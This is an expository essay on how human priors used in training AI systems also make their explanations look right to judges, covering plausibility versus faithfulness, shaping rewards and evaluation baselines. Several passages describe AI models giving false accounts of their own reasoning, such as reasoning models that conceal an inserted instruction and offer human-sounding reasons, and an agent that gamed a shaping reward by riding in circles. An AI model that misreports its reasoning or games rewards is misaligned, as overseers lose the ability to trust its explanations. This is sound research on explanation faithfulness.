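# Circular evaluation of AI explanations: when the human priors used in training also decide which explanations look right

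## How approval of an explanation can become circular

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system produced a particular output. It may be a set of highlighted words, a heat map over an image or a paragraph of text. Developers use explanations to find faults, and auditors and users rely on them to decide how far to trust a system, so the explanations themselves need checking. A common check is to ask people whether an explanation looks right, or to compare it with reasons that people wrote down earlier. The check becomes circular when the same human beliefs have already shaped the system or its explanations during training. People then approve of explanations that repeat their own beliefs, and their approval is weak evidence of how the system works.

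*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019), a small study of film reviews, shows how easily this can happen. It tested whether a text classifier explains its decisions better when it is also trained on human explanations. The data were 2,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. In 1,800 of them, annotators had already marked the passages that supported the label, about 8 sentences in a typical review of 32. The researchers used those 1,800 reviews to train two neural networks that give each sentence a weight and classify the review from the weighted sum of its sentences. The networks differed only in how they learned these weights. One learned them from the positive and negative labels alone. The other also learned from the annotators' marks, so that its weight for a sentence was its estimate of the probability that a person would mark that sentence.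 Each network's explanation was the three sentences with the largest weights.

Crowd workers then saw two copies of a new review, each with three sentences highlighted by one of the networks, and either chose the copy whose highlights best supported the classification or called it a draw. Across 166 reviews, they preferred the network trained on human marks 43.47% of the time and the other network 20.48% of the time, and called a draw 36.14% of the time. In one positive review, for example, the network trained on human marks highlighted praise for the acting, while two of the other network's three sentences described the plot.

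Strout and colleagues compared the two networks carefully, screening out unreliable workers and requiring at least two to agree. But the annotators had selected the text that most supported their verdict, and the workers chose the highlights that best supported the verdict. These tasks are nearly the same, so training a network on the annotators' selections also trains it to do well in the workers' evaluation. The researchers said they aimed to measure how useful the explanations were to people, and they did not test separately whether the highlighted sentences had produced the classification.

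A human prior is a belief about what matters in a task that people put into training, such as the annotators' belief about which sentences matter in a film review. People can put priors into training through marked reasons, demonstrations or ratings. The judge is whoever or whatever scores an explanation. Here the crowd workers were the judge, but in other studies it can be a model. A confirmation loop occurs when the same human prior both steers training and sets the standard by which the judge scores explanations.

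### Plausibility and faithfulness

The crowd workers measured plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a classifier decides by counting commas, a faithful explanation of it will seem absurd to most people.

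Jacovi and Goldberg list the film-review study among systems in which plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. This is a little harsh, because they had in mind systems in which a separate component writes an explanation after the fact. In the film-review network, the weights that pick out the highlighted sentences also control how much each sentence contributes to the classification, so a sentence with a weight near zero cannot have contributed much. Still, the highlights cover only 3 of about 32 sentences and don't show which words in them affected the classification, so the link between highlight and decision is partial, and its strength is unknown.

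Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgement of an explanation's quality out of any test of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to "gold labels", the answers that human annotators have marked as correct. These labels reflect human priors about what the model *should* do, so they shift the evaluation back towards plausibility.

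A test of faithfulness should therefore work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Both networks had classified all 166 film reviews correctly, so the comparison left out the reviews on which human reasons and the model's reasons were most likely to differ. Strout and colleagues looked briefly at the reviews that both networks got wrong. The network trained on human marks tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other network highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. Perhaps the highlights showed what had misled the network trained on human marks, or perhaps that network had become good at finding support for whatever label it gave. There were too few cases to draw conclusions from, and a vote on which highlights best support the label could not distinguish these two possibilities even with more cases.

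There is also no fixed answer key that could replace the judge. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness depends on a model's own decisions and how they change when the input changes. A phrase that influences one model may have no effect on another, but human marks stay the same whichever model is being examined.

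Researchers have drawn this distinction for years but apply it unevenly. In *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) declined to call agreement with human reasons "accuracy", since it may show only the humans' reasoning and not the model's. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats such agreement as a common proxy for plausibility and describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Yet the instructions in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, ask annotators to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5 based on the highlighted text and the predicted label. An annotator who sees only these cannot know what the model did with the highlighted words.

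Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, come close to describing this circularity. They trained classifiers on human-marked reasons and scored the explanations against marks of the same kind. They then decided against a separate human study because they considered it equivalent to the annotation already done. They were right, so a favourable result from such a study would have added almost no independent evidence.

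### Three situations that look the same to a judge

Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and the explanation highlights the word "disappointed". Most judges would approve of this explanation. At least three different things may have happened.

The classifier may in fact have based its decision on the word "disappointed". Training on human reasons can cause this, and is often meant to. Resck and colleagues trained their classifiers partly on the marked passages alone, and pushed them to respond more strongly to those passages than to random words from the same text. The tool that produced the explanations never saw the marks, so they argue that if its explanations moved towards the human ones, the model's decisions must have changed. This assumes that the tool is itself faithful, as they acknowledge. In their main experiment, on social-media posts from a hate-speech collection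 called HateXplain, agreement with human marks rose by 1.11 percentage points and accuracy fell by 0.80. In two standard deletion tests of faithfulness, sufficiency (whether the highlighted words alone preserve the model's confidence) improved by 0.25, and comprehensiveness (how far removing those words lowers confidence) got worse by 0.03.

A more recent study found a far larger gain in agreement. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained the language model BERT so that its attention, the weights it places on different words, would match human marks. On HateXplain, agreement with people rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT to 0.539, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much confidence the model loses when the highlighted words are removed, slipped from 0.447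 to 0.417, so those words still mattered to the model. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013 (lower is better on their scale). Agreement therefore quadrupled without a comparable gain in faithfulness. The gap may be partly explained by the design of the main experiment, in which the researchers trained a single attention head, one of many parallel components in BERT, to match the marks and then took the explanation from that same head.

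When the model does use the human concept, training has succeeded and the judge is right to approve the explanation. A match between an explanation and a human prior therefore doesn't prove the explanation wrong, and an evaluator who rejected every familiar explanation would also reject correct ones.

Alternatively, the model may have used something else while the explanation repeated the human concept. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) construct an example from a classifier in which a selector picks out words and a predictor receives only those words. The selector has been trained to imitate the reasons people marked. The classifier is given a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is disappointed that the film is so short. In the example's training data, "Iran" goes with negative reviews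 more reliably than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". But people avoid giving a country's name as their reason for disliking a film. The selector can therefore infer "negative" from "Iran" and pass on "disappointed", from which the predictor reaches the same result. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the prediction, though nothing in the explanation would lead a judge to expect it.

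That example is invented, but Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, produced something similar in three open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where Einstein normally appeared more than 99% of the time. They then inserted into the model's reasoning an instruction to leave Einstein out, with either an absurd motive (hatred of humans) or a respectable one (pseudo-scientists have misused his name). With the absurd motive, the expected item appeared in 8% to 26% of answers, depending on the model. When asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases with the absurd motive and 14.2% to 70.9% with the respectable one. Otherwise they tended to give reasons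 a person might give, such as having favoured scientists who did most of their work within the century.

Hao and colleagues put the follow-up question to all 30,000 altered runs, including those in which the expected item had stayed on the list, which lowers the disclosure rates. This cannot explain a rate of 1.0%, which came from a model that dropped the item more than 90% of the time. The models did not need training on marked reasons to give such answers. As *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) observes, training on vast amounts of human writing already pushes language models towards answers that sound human.

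The remaining possibility is that the explanation method returns the human concept whatever the model does. Some methods do this by design. *Rationalization* (2017) describes a program that learns from human explanations to turn an agent's situation and action into what a person in the agent's place would most likely say. The text need not reflect how the agent decided. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) used the same idea and ran two studies of how people perceived the results. A second agent that made the same move in the same situation for different reasons would receive the same explanation, and presumably the same ratings. Other methods do this by accident. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) warned that judging by eye can favour compelling pictures that are insensitive to the model, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts how most of the methods tested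 gave similar heat maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels.

### How much an approval is worth

In all three situations the judge sees the word "disappointed" and approves. How much should that approval change anyone's mind about whether the explanation is faithful? The answer follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the rule in its odds form is:

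P(faithful | approve) / P(unfaithful | approve) = [P(approve | faithful) / P(approve | unfaithful)] × [P(faithful) / P(unfaithful)]

The last fraction is the odds that the explanation is faithful before anyone has judged it. Approval affects the result only through the middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the judge approves of faithful explanations with how often the judge approves of unfaithful ones. If the judge approves of both equally often, approval is no evidence of faithfulness, however high the approval rate.

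The numbers below are made up for illustration. In this example, the explanation is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful before the judgement.

| | Before training towards the judge's taste | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(approve \| faithful) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| P(approve \| unfaithful) | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.12 |
| Confidence in faithfulness after an approval | 75% | 53% |
| Share of all explanations approved | 60% | 90% |

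Before training, an approval raises confidence in the explanation from 50% to 75%. After training, it raises confidence only to 53%, so approval is hardly worth asking for. Meanwhile, the overall approval rate has risen from 60% to 90%, so an evaluator who tracks only approval will report a clear improvement even though each approval now provides almost no information.

Adding more judges is of limited help. Matching one approval at a ratio of 3 takes about ten independent approvals at a ratio of 1.12, and judges who share a human prior are not independent, because an unfaithful explanation that fools one tends to fool the others. Rejections remain more informative than approvals. In the right-hand column, a rejection lowers confidence that the explanation is faithful from 50% to 25%, because the judge rejects unfaithful explanations three times as often as faithful ones, but the judge rejects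 only one explanation in ten.

The calculation holds the starting odds fixed, but training may well change them. If training on human reasons leads the model to use the human concept, explanations that name the concept will more often be faithful. Suppose the starting probability rises to 80%. An approval with a ratio of 1.12 then raises it to about 82%. High confidence may be justified in that case, but nearly all of it must come from whatever evidence supported the 80%.

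Sorting explanations into faithful and unfaithful is also a simplification. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found. The same arithmetic works for any threshold, such as "faithful enough to rely on in an audit". The harder problem is estimating the two probabilities. The crowd workers' figures of 43% and 20% provide neither, because they do not separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. To estimate P(approve | unfaithful), an evaluator must measure how often judges approve of explanations already known to be unfaithful.

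### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain researchers call a related problem double dipping, which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to test a hypothesis about it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated it on brain scans of people who were looking at pictures of objects and performing one of two judgement tasks. The researchers used all the data to pick the spots in a brain region that seemed to respond to the experiment, then tried to decode from those spots which kind of picture a person had seen and which task the person was doing. The decoding was more than 90% correct for both, where guessing would give 50%, but the same procedure did just as well on random numbers.

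When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the spots with independent data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the kind of picture fell to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The circular analysis had given the same excellent score to the real finding about the pictures and the false one about the task. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this type in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were all wrong, because a circular analysis can also give a high score to a true finding. Similarly, an explanation of an AI system can look familiar and still be faithful.

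Fresh data usually fixes double dipping, but it does not fix this problem. The crowd workers in the film-review study judged reviews that neither network had been trained on, but they still brought the same belief about what counts as a reason. A closer comparison is what Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls circular analysis of knowledge. Rubinov considers an analysis circular if it accepts a model because the model passed a test that almost always accepts it. In the terms used above, both approval probabilities are close to 1. In circular analysis of knowledge, this happens because researchers compare a new hypothesis with an alternative so weak that it leaves out what everyone already knows, and collecting more data does not help.

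To check that the network trained without human marks gave reasonable explanations, Strout and colleagues compared its highlights with three sentences drawn at random from the review. Workers preferred the network's sentences by 57.23% to 15.66%. Someone who had read many film reviews but knew nothing about the network could probably have picked sentences that workers preferred to random ones too.

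## Tracing where human priors entered training

The loop in the film-review study was easy to find because Strout and colleagues described both the annotators' task and the crowd workers' task. In most systems, human beliefs enter by several routes, and often nobody has recorded them all. An evaluation should therefore start by listing the beliefs that people put into the system. For each one, the evaluator notes how it got in, which record shows it, what an explanation that repeats it would look like, and whether the judge shares it.

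Human priors usually enter training through six channels: demonstrations, shaping rewards, concept labels, marked reasons, ratings of outputs and human-written text. Demonstrations and shaping rewards need the most care, because they teach a system what to do without determining why it does it.

### Demonstrations

A person who teaches by demonstration records their actions, and training fits a model to copy them. Suppose a driver brakes when a pedestrian steps into the road. The recording contains the camera images and the braking, but not the driver's reason. The driver's belief that pedestrians matter affects the model only through when the driver braked, so the model could copy the braking equally well by relying on any other cue that reliably appears at those moments.

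Researchers call this problem causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other's have the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recordings closely. On the road, the network with the dashboard in view drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking.

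The same pattern appears in real experiments. de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action as a small number on the screen of the video game Pong. An imitator that could see this number predicted unseen demonstrations better than one that could not, but played worse. They also cite a driving simulation by other researchers. A network that received the car's past positions predicted demonstrations better than one that did not (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

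An explanation such as "it braked because of the pedestrian" repeats the demonstrator's reason, so almost any judge will accept it. A high score on unseen demonstrations does not support the explanation, since models that drove worse scored better on them. To check it, an evaluator can ask for a list of everything the model could see, alongside what the demonstrator was responding to. Indicator lights, current speed and earlier actions are suspect inputs because they result from the demonstrator's decisions.

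Such a list gives candidate cues, but it takes an experiment to find the one the model uses. De Haan and colleagues trained a single policy that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept those that earned the most reward. On two standard control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. It worked less well when they scrambled the inputs so that each one mixed several factors, as image pixels do.

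The problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It also records a dispute about the cause, with some researchers blaming the mismatch between the recorded situations and those the imitator's own actions lead to. The dispute matters little for judging an explanation, because on either account a model can copy a person's actions without sharing the person's reasons.

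### Shaping rewards

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from a reward. The reward for the actual goal may come rarely, perhaps only at the end of a game, so designers often add a shaping reward for steps they think are useful. The agent learns a policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or one action. Explanations also differ in which part of the agent they are based on, and this matters because a shaping reward can greatly change the value function without changing the policy.

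The clearest case is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F to the true reward R never changes which policies are optimal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies

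Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The two middle terms are F. The quantity Q − Φ therefore satisfies the original equation with R + F in place of R, which makes it the optimal action value of the shaped task. It follows that the optimal state value changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). Within any one state, every action loses the same amount, so the best action remains the best. (Without discounting, the proof also needs the potential of the final state to be zero.)

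Suppose two states differ only in a feature the designer favours, such as whether a delivery robot is on a marked lane. The true value is 0.9 in both. The designer sets the potential at 0 off the lane and 2 on it. The table also includes a second-best action, worth 0.6, to show what happens to the choice of action.

| | Off the lane | On the lane |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the best action | 0.9 | 0.9 |
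| True value of the second-best action | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Potential Φ | 0 | 2 |
| Shaped value of the best action | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Shaped value of the second-best action | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Gap between the two actions | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A tool that identifies the inputs with the most influence on the value network will pick out the lane, because moving the robot onto it shifts the output by 2.0, more than six times the gap between the best action and the second best. A heat map will highlight the lane, and the designer, who thinks the lane is important, will probably approve, even though the policy can ignore the lane completely and still be optimal.

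The sign of the lane's influence is a useful clue. The value is lower on the lane because the robot received its bonus on arriving there and will lose it on leaving. A heat map that shows only the strength of an influence omits the sign. An explanation that kept it would show the lane lowering the value of the robot's position, and a careful judge might ask why. Klassen also notes that if the potential equals the true optimal value everywhere, the shaped value is zero everywhere. A value network that had learned perfectly would then show nothing of the designer's belief. In general, such a network shows V − Φ, the designer's error with its sign reversed.

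Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but has the potential, Φ, added to its starting values. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and their behaviour is indistinguishable under a broad class of rules for choosing actions. Their values, however, always differ by Φ, so explanations read from those values could differ for two agents that behave identically.

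Potential-based shaping works like a starting guess, which training may not correct if it stops early. The 1999 theorem is about optimal policies, so a half-trained robot may still favour the lane. The theorem shows that the policy need not use the designer's feature, but finding out whether it does requires testing the policy.

Explanations of value functions can mislead even without shaping. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, studied explanations that credit each input with its average effect on an output as the inputs become known one by one. In one example, an agent moves on a small grid where the best action is always north. The two squares in the lower row have a value of 8 and the two in the upper row have a value of 9, so the average is 8.5. When the agent is in the lower row, the explanation credits the row with −0.5, although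 the agent would go north from either row. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), they found that the explanation can also give no credit to inputs that determine the move. An optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value is always zero and every square gets zero credit, even the two squares that force the player to block.

Explaining the policy avoids this, but it doesn't explain the agent's success. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent that turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, at a junction where both turns are equally good. The sign determines the action but doesn't affect the outcome. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats behaviour, outcome and predicted value as three separate things to explain. An inventory should record which of them an explanation is about, because a judge who reads "the lane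 matters" will usually assume it is about behaviour.

### Shaping that changes the policy

Shaping that is not potential-based carries no such guarantee. Klassen gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction and subtracts nothing for moving back, riding in circles earns more points than reaching the goal. This happened in 1998, when a simulated bicycle trained by Randløv and Alstrøm circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With potential-based shaping, the bicycle would lose on the way back whatever it had gained on the way out. In tasks without discounting, such shaping adds up to zero around any closed loop, which gives designers a quick check.

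An explanation that names the designer's feature may be true when the shaping has changed the policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) quotes a team whose reward favoured the middle of the track and who reported that their car "will always try to remain in the track center". If the delivery robot had received a flat bonus for every second on the lane, it might well have learned to seek out the lane, and the heat map that misled the judge under potential-based shaping would then be roughly right. Because the heat map looks the same in both cases, the judge has to check the reward code to find out which kind of shaping the agent received.

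Shaping without the guarantee is probably more common. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on it. Of the 19 driving papers in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, 13 clearly used shaped rewards. None of the eight that the review examined closely explained which part of the reward was shaping and which was the real goal. Only one paper in ten gave a thorough account of its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step, and the reviewers had to write to the other teams for the details.

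Human priors also enter training less visibly, through repeated adjustments to the reward. In the same review, all eight teams that described how they had designed their reward said they had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfying policy. A designer who keeps tuning until the driving looks right puts a belief about good driving into the system, even if no term in the final formula represents it. An evaluator should therefore ask for the earlier versions of the reward as well as the last one. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a suitable record, which developers keep updating with what the system optimises, why they chose it and what evidence would challenge their assumptions.

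### Labels, marks, ratings and text

People add a prior through concept labels when they choose a vocabulary, such as wing colour for birds, and label examples with it to train a model to predict those concepts. In some designs, called concept bottlenecks, the model then decides from the predicted concepts alone. An explanation that lists these concepts repeats the prior, and it cannot include anything left out of the vocabulary. The relevant records are the vocabulary, the labelling rules and the names of the people who wrote them.

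Reasons that annotators mark influence the explanation more directly, as in the film-review study. An explanation that repeats them highlights the expected words or image region. Here the evaluator needs the annotators' instructions, to compare them with the judges' instructions, and the training objective, to see how much weight the marks had.

People rate outputs by scoring or comparing them, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Gilbert and colleagues point out that even a user's thumbs up or thumbs down can act as a reward for a chatbot. It matters whether the raters saw explanations or only answers. If they saw explanations and preferred tidy, step-by-step ones, the model will have learned to write tidy steps, and later judges with similar tastes will approve. Rating guidelines and a sample of rated outputs are better evidence of what raters saw and preferred than a summary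 of the average score.

Human-written text is the hardest channel to trace, because language models learn from so much of it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of its effect. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two internal paths, one that estimated the answer and another that worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the account of the two paths may be incomplete.

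When a language model explains addition by talking about carrying the 1, we can't trace which of the many texts it learned this from. It is practical to assume that the model was trained on every common human explanation of a task. If a textbook could have supplied the model's explanation, then the fact that it sounds right is not evidence that it is accurate.

### Two systems with the overlap built in

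Developers sometimes deliberately use the same human prior to train an agent and to explain it. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) wanted one set of explanations to both speed up an agent's learning and help people understand the agent. For the game Connect 4, they listed concepts from known strategy, such as blocking an opponent's win or holding the centre. For Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft gently, they took the concepts from the existing reward function, which covers position, speed, tilt, leg contact and fuel.

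Hand-written rules labeled moves with concepts, and templates turned the labels into sentences like "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". A matching model then learned to pair each move with its sentence. During training, the agent received a shaping reward when this model matched its move to a meaningful concept. After training, the same model chose the sentences that people read.

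In Connect 4 the agent earned 1 point for holding the centre, 1 for an open three-in-a-row, 5 for blocking a win and 10 for winning. These flat bonuses were not deducted later, so they may have changed the policy, and the agent may have come to value the centre. The explanations cannot confirm this because the matching model receives only the position before and after the move and some facts about the game, with nothing from inside the agent. As with the program in *Rationalization*, any player who made the same move would get the same sentence. That sentence may correctly describe what the move achieves on the board, which makes it useful for teaching, but it does not show why the agent chose the move.

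Das and colleagues measured the effect on the agent and on people. The Connect 4 agent trained with the shaping rewards reached a similar win rate to an agent trained without them, using about 200,000 fewer training samples. In Lunar Lander, the agent with shaping rewards did about as well as one with the expert-written reward. Connect 4's win rate is the most independent measure in the study because it depends on the rules of the game, not on anyone's list of concepts. The Connect 4 result is good evidence that the concepts helped the agent learn, but it doesn't test whether the sentences describe the agent's decisions.

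Seventy-five novices played scored games of Connect 4 before and after watching the trained agent. Scores rose by 0.215 on average for those who read the system's explanations and fell by 0.039 for those who saw none. But the score was the average reward per move under the reward function used to train the agent. Under the published point values, a player who blocks three wins and then loses after ten moves scores 1.5 per move, while one who makes one three-in-a-row and wins in ten moves scores 1.1. Players who read the explanations had learned from them what earned points, so counting wins would have been a fairer test.

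In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants, those given plain explanations did no better than those given none (−0.043 against −0.051). Only a version that left out minor concepts and grouped repeated actions produced a clear gain (0.156). This offers some reassurance that repeating the scoring concepts does not guarantee a better score. Participants in every group, including those whose scores had not improved, tended to agree that their play had got better, and those who had read explanations tended to agree that these had helped. None of the measures tested faithfulness.

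Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, brought people in at a later stage, when choosing among finished models. They wanted a model M that fits the data X and that people can also follow, and they wrote this as

p(M | X) ∝ p(X | M) × p(M)

The first factor on the right is high for accurate models. The second is a statistical prior, a preference among models that does not depend on the data. To estimate it, the researchers showed participants a model's explanation and timed how long they took to work out which label the model would give to an example. Faster answers gave the model a higher score.

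The researchers trained 500 decision trees for each of two tasks, telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and predicting income from census data, and set a minimum accuracy for each. An algorithm then picked ten trees per task, one at a time, using people's response times on earlier trees to predict which tree they would find easiest. Seven machine learning researchers took part for the census data and nine for the mushrooms. Response times fell during the search, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. The search moved towards trees with few branching points and short paths for the mushrooms, and trees that used few features for the census.

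Here too, the people whose speed guided the search also supplied the evidence that it had worked. To check for simple practice effects, Lage and colleagues gave one person the same quiz ten times, and that person became only about two seconds faster. New participants would have been a stronger check. But the circularity matters far less than in *State2Explanation*, because the explanation was the decision tree itself. Anyone who follows the tree correctly arrives at the model's own answer, and participants did so more than 85% of the time. Human preferences determined which accurate tree was selected, but they could not make an explanation of that tree unfaithful.

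That protection weakens when the model is a neural network. The method then explains each prediction with a small tree fitted to the network's behaviour near that input, and the tree must agree with the network on at least 90% of nearby test points. Selecting models by people's speed would therefore favour networks whose trees are easy to read. When the network's answer hardly varies around an input, the method cannot fit a tree and gives that input the best possible score. Lage and colleagues tested this version only in simulation, using computed measures such as path length instead of people.

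### A sample inventory

An inventory of several of these cases might look like the table below. The last column should cover the scoring formula as well as the people, because a formula can encode a belief that the people do not hold.

| Human prior | Channel | Explanation that would repeat it | Does the judge share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers brake for pedestrians | Demonstrations | "It braked because a pedestrian stepped out" | Yes, almost anyone would |
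| A robot should keep to the marked lane | Shaping reward | A heat map of the value network that lights up the lane | Yes if the designer is the judge; an outsider may not |
| The centre is strong in Connect 4 | Concept labels and shaping reward | "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance" | Novice players perhaps not at first; the scoring formula does |
| Praise and complaints are the reasons for a film reviewer's verdict | Marked reasons | Highlighted praise for the acting | Yes, the crowd workers' task was nearly the annotators' task |
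| A good answer shows orderly steps | Ratings of outputs | A tidy list of steps | Yes if the judges follow the raters' guidelines |
| A good model is one that people can follow quickly | Response times used to select a model | A small decision tree | Yes, the same people guided the search and supplied the result |
| Adding means carrying the 1 | Human-written text | "I added 6 and 9 and carried the 1" | Yes, anyone who learned it at school |

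## Comparing with explanations made from prior knowledge or from untrained networks

Listing the human priors shows where a confirmation loop could arise, but not how much it raises the scores. Two tests can measure this without retraining the system. In one, someone who has never seen the system writes the explanation. In the other, the evaluator runs the same analysis on a network that lacks the mechanism the explanation is supposed to describe. If either test gives a score close to the original, the original score is weak evidence about the system.

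### Explanations written without seeing the system

A prior-only baseline is the score of an explanation written from general knowledge and the input, without access to the system. In the film-review study, for example, an evaluator could ask someone who knew nothing about either network to highlight three sentences in each review. Judges would then score these highlights alongside the networks' own, without knowing which were which. Only the excess counts in favour of the system's explanation:

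excess = score of the system's explanation − prior-only baseline

Suppose judges approve 90% of a system's explanations and 85% of explanations written from general knowledge, without access to the system. General knowledge can then account for 85 of the 90 points, and only the other 5 require information from the system. The 85% is also an estimate of P(approve | unfaithful), the probability in Bayes' rule that evaluators usually lack, though a rough one because some explanations written without access will happen to be correct.

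The excess over the baseline means little when the baseline is weak, and random sentences like those in the film-review study are too easy to beat. A useful baseline comes from a person or model trying to produce a convincing explanation in the same format and length as the system's. If the explanation method has access to the system's output, the baseline writer should have it too.

### Participants and observers in psychology

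The idea comes from research on how well people explain their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In some of the evidence they reviewed, people did not know that a stimulus had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour using general theories about what usually causes such behaviour. An outsider with the same theories should then give much the same explanation.

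Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, describe the test that follows from this. Participants in an experiment explain what they did, while observers read a general description of the situation and predict how the participants would react. If participants are consistently more accurate than observers, they must have a private source of information. Nisbett and Wilson held that the participants' accounts resembled the observers' guesses and so gave no sign of such a source. According to Johansson and colleagues, later attempts to refine the comparison were inconclusive, partly because so many things can influence both groups' reports, and this line of research stalled.

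Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, returned to the comparison with a better measure of how people actually chose. In one study, people made 100 choices between homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between the estimated and reported weights was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. A similar study with films gave 0.57.

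Other participants then acted as observers, each seeing all of one person's choices and estimating that person's weights. Unlike the original participants, the observers could earn a bonus for accuracy.

| | People's own reports | Observers' estimates | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes to rent | 0.80 | about 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 | 0.25 |

This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson, because people knew something about their choices that paid observers could not work out. It also shows why people's margin over observers matters more than their raw score. People described their choices of homes more accurately than their choices of films, but the film study is better evidence of self-knowledge because observers did much worse in it.

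Some features of the experiment made accurate reporting easier. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute. Participants may also have used private knowledge about themselves instead of introspection. Morris and colleagues found no sign of this when they checked whether observers were more accurate about people of a similar background, but background is a rough proxy for what people know about themselves.

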